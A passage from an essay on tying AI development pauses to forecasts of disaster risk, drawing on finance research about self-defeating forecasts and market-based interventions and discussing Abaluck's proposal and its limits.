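People can make a forecast wrong by acting on it, and an automatic trigger can make this unavoidable. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 40% if development continues and 4% if it pauses, and the law requires a pause whenever the forecast is above 10%. Any forecast above 10% triggers the pause and makes the true chance 4%, while any other forecast lets development continue and makes it 40%, so no forecast is accurate. The earlier example had a self-consistent forecast because the response grew smoothly with the number announced, whereas here it jumps at 10%.

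*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies the same problem in financial markets. A company's board may look at the share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive. But a middling price can mean that the executive is mediocre, or that the executive is terrible and investors expect the board to replace them. Similarly, a 4% forecast of disaster could mean that AI is fairly safe, or that it is very dangerous and the forecaster expects a pause.

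Bond and colleagues find that decision-makers can interpret the price correctly if they have fairly precise information of their own. With less precise information they may intervene too much or too little, and with poor information they can't rely on the price at all. Regulators would therefore still need their own inspectors. A second market on whether they will intervene would also help. A 4% forecast of disaster is reassuring if the second market gives a pause a 2% chance, but it is a warning if that chance is 95%.

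Abaluck also wants the systems to use prediction market prices, but expected government action can make market prices less informative. Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) show that investors with bad news have less reason to trade on it if the government will step in and prevent the loss. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, conclude that a government may sometimes do better by committing to rely less on market prices.

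Abaluck's main forecasts avoid the contradiction in the 40% example because they estimate what would happen if the work continued. The forecast can stay at 40% even when everyone expects a pause. But if the pause happens, nobody finds out whether 40% was right. Regulators would observe outcomes mainly for forecasts below the threshold, so they could learn whether the systems missed dangers but not whether they raised false alarms. Forecasts that assume the work continues also don't show which remedy would work. Abaluck notes that finding out would require comparing the risk under different policies, and that the comparisons would depend heavily on each policy's details.

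Labs might respond by hiding information. Abaluck proposes escalating penalties for this, including fines, loss of permission to train frontier models and criminal liability. Labs might also become more careful, which is the purpose of the rule.

A law like this would be a written response function, stating the response to each level of forecast risk. Forecasters could read it instead of estimating it from a few years of ambiguous evidence. They would still have to judge whether a government would obey the law when a pause was expensive and a rival was close behind. The EU's delays to its AI Act and Trump's repeal of Biden's order give reason to doubt that it would.
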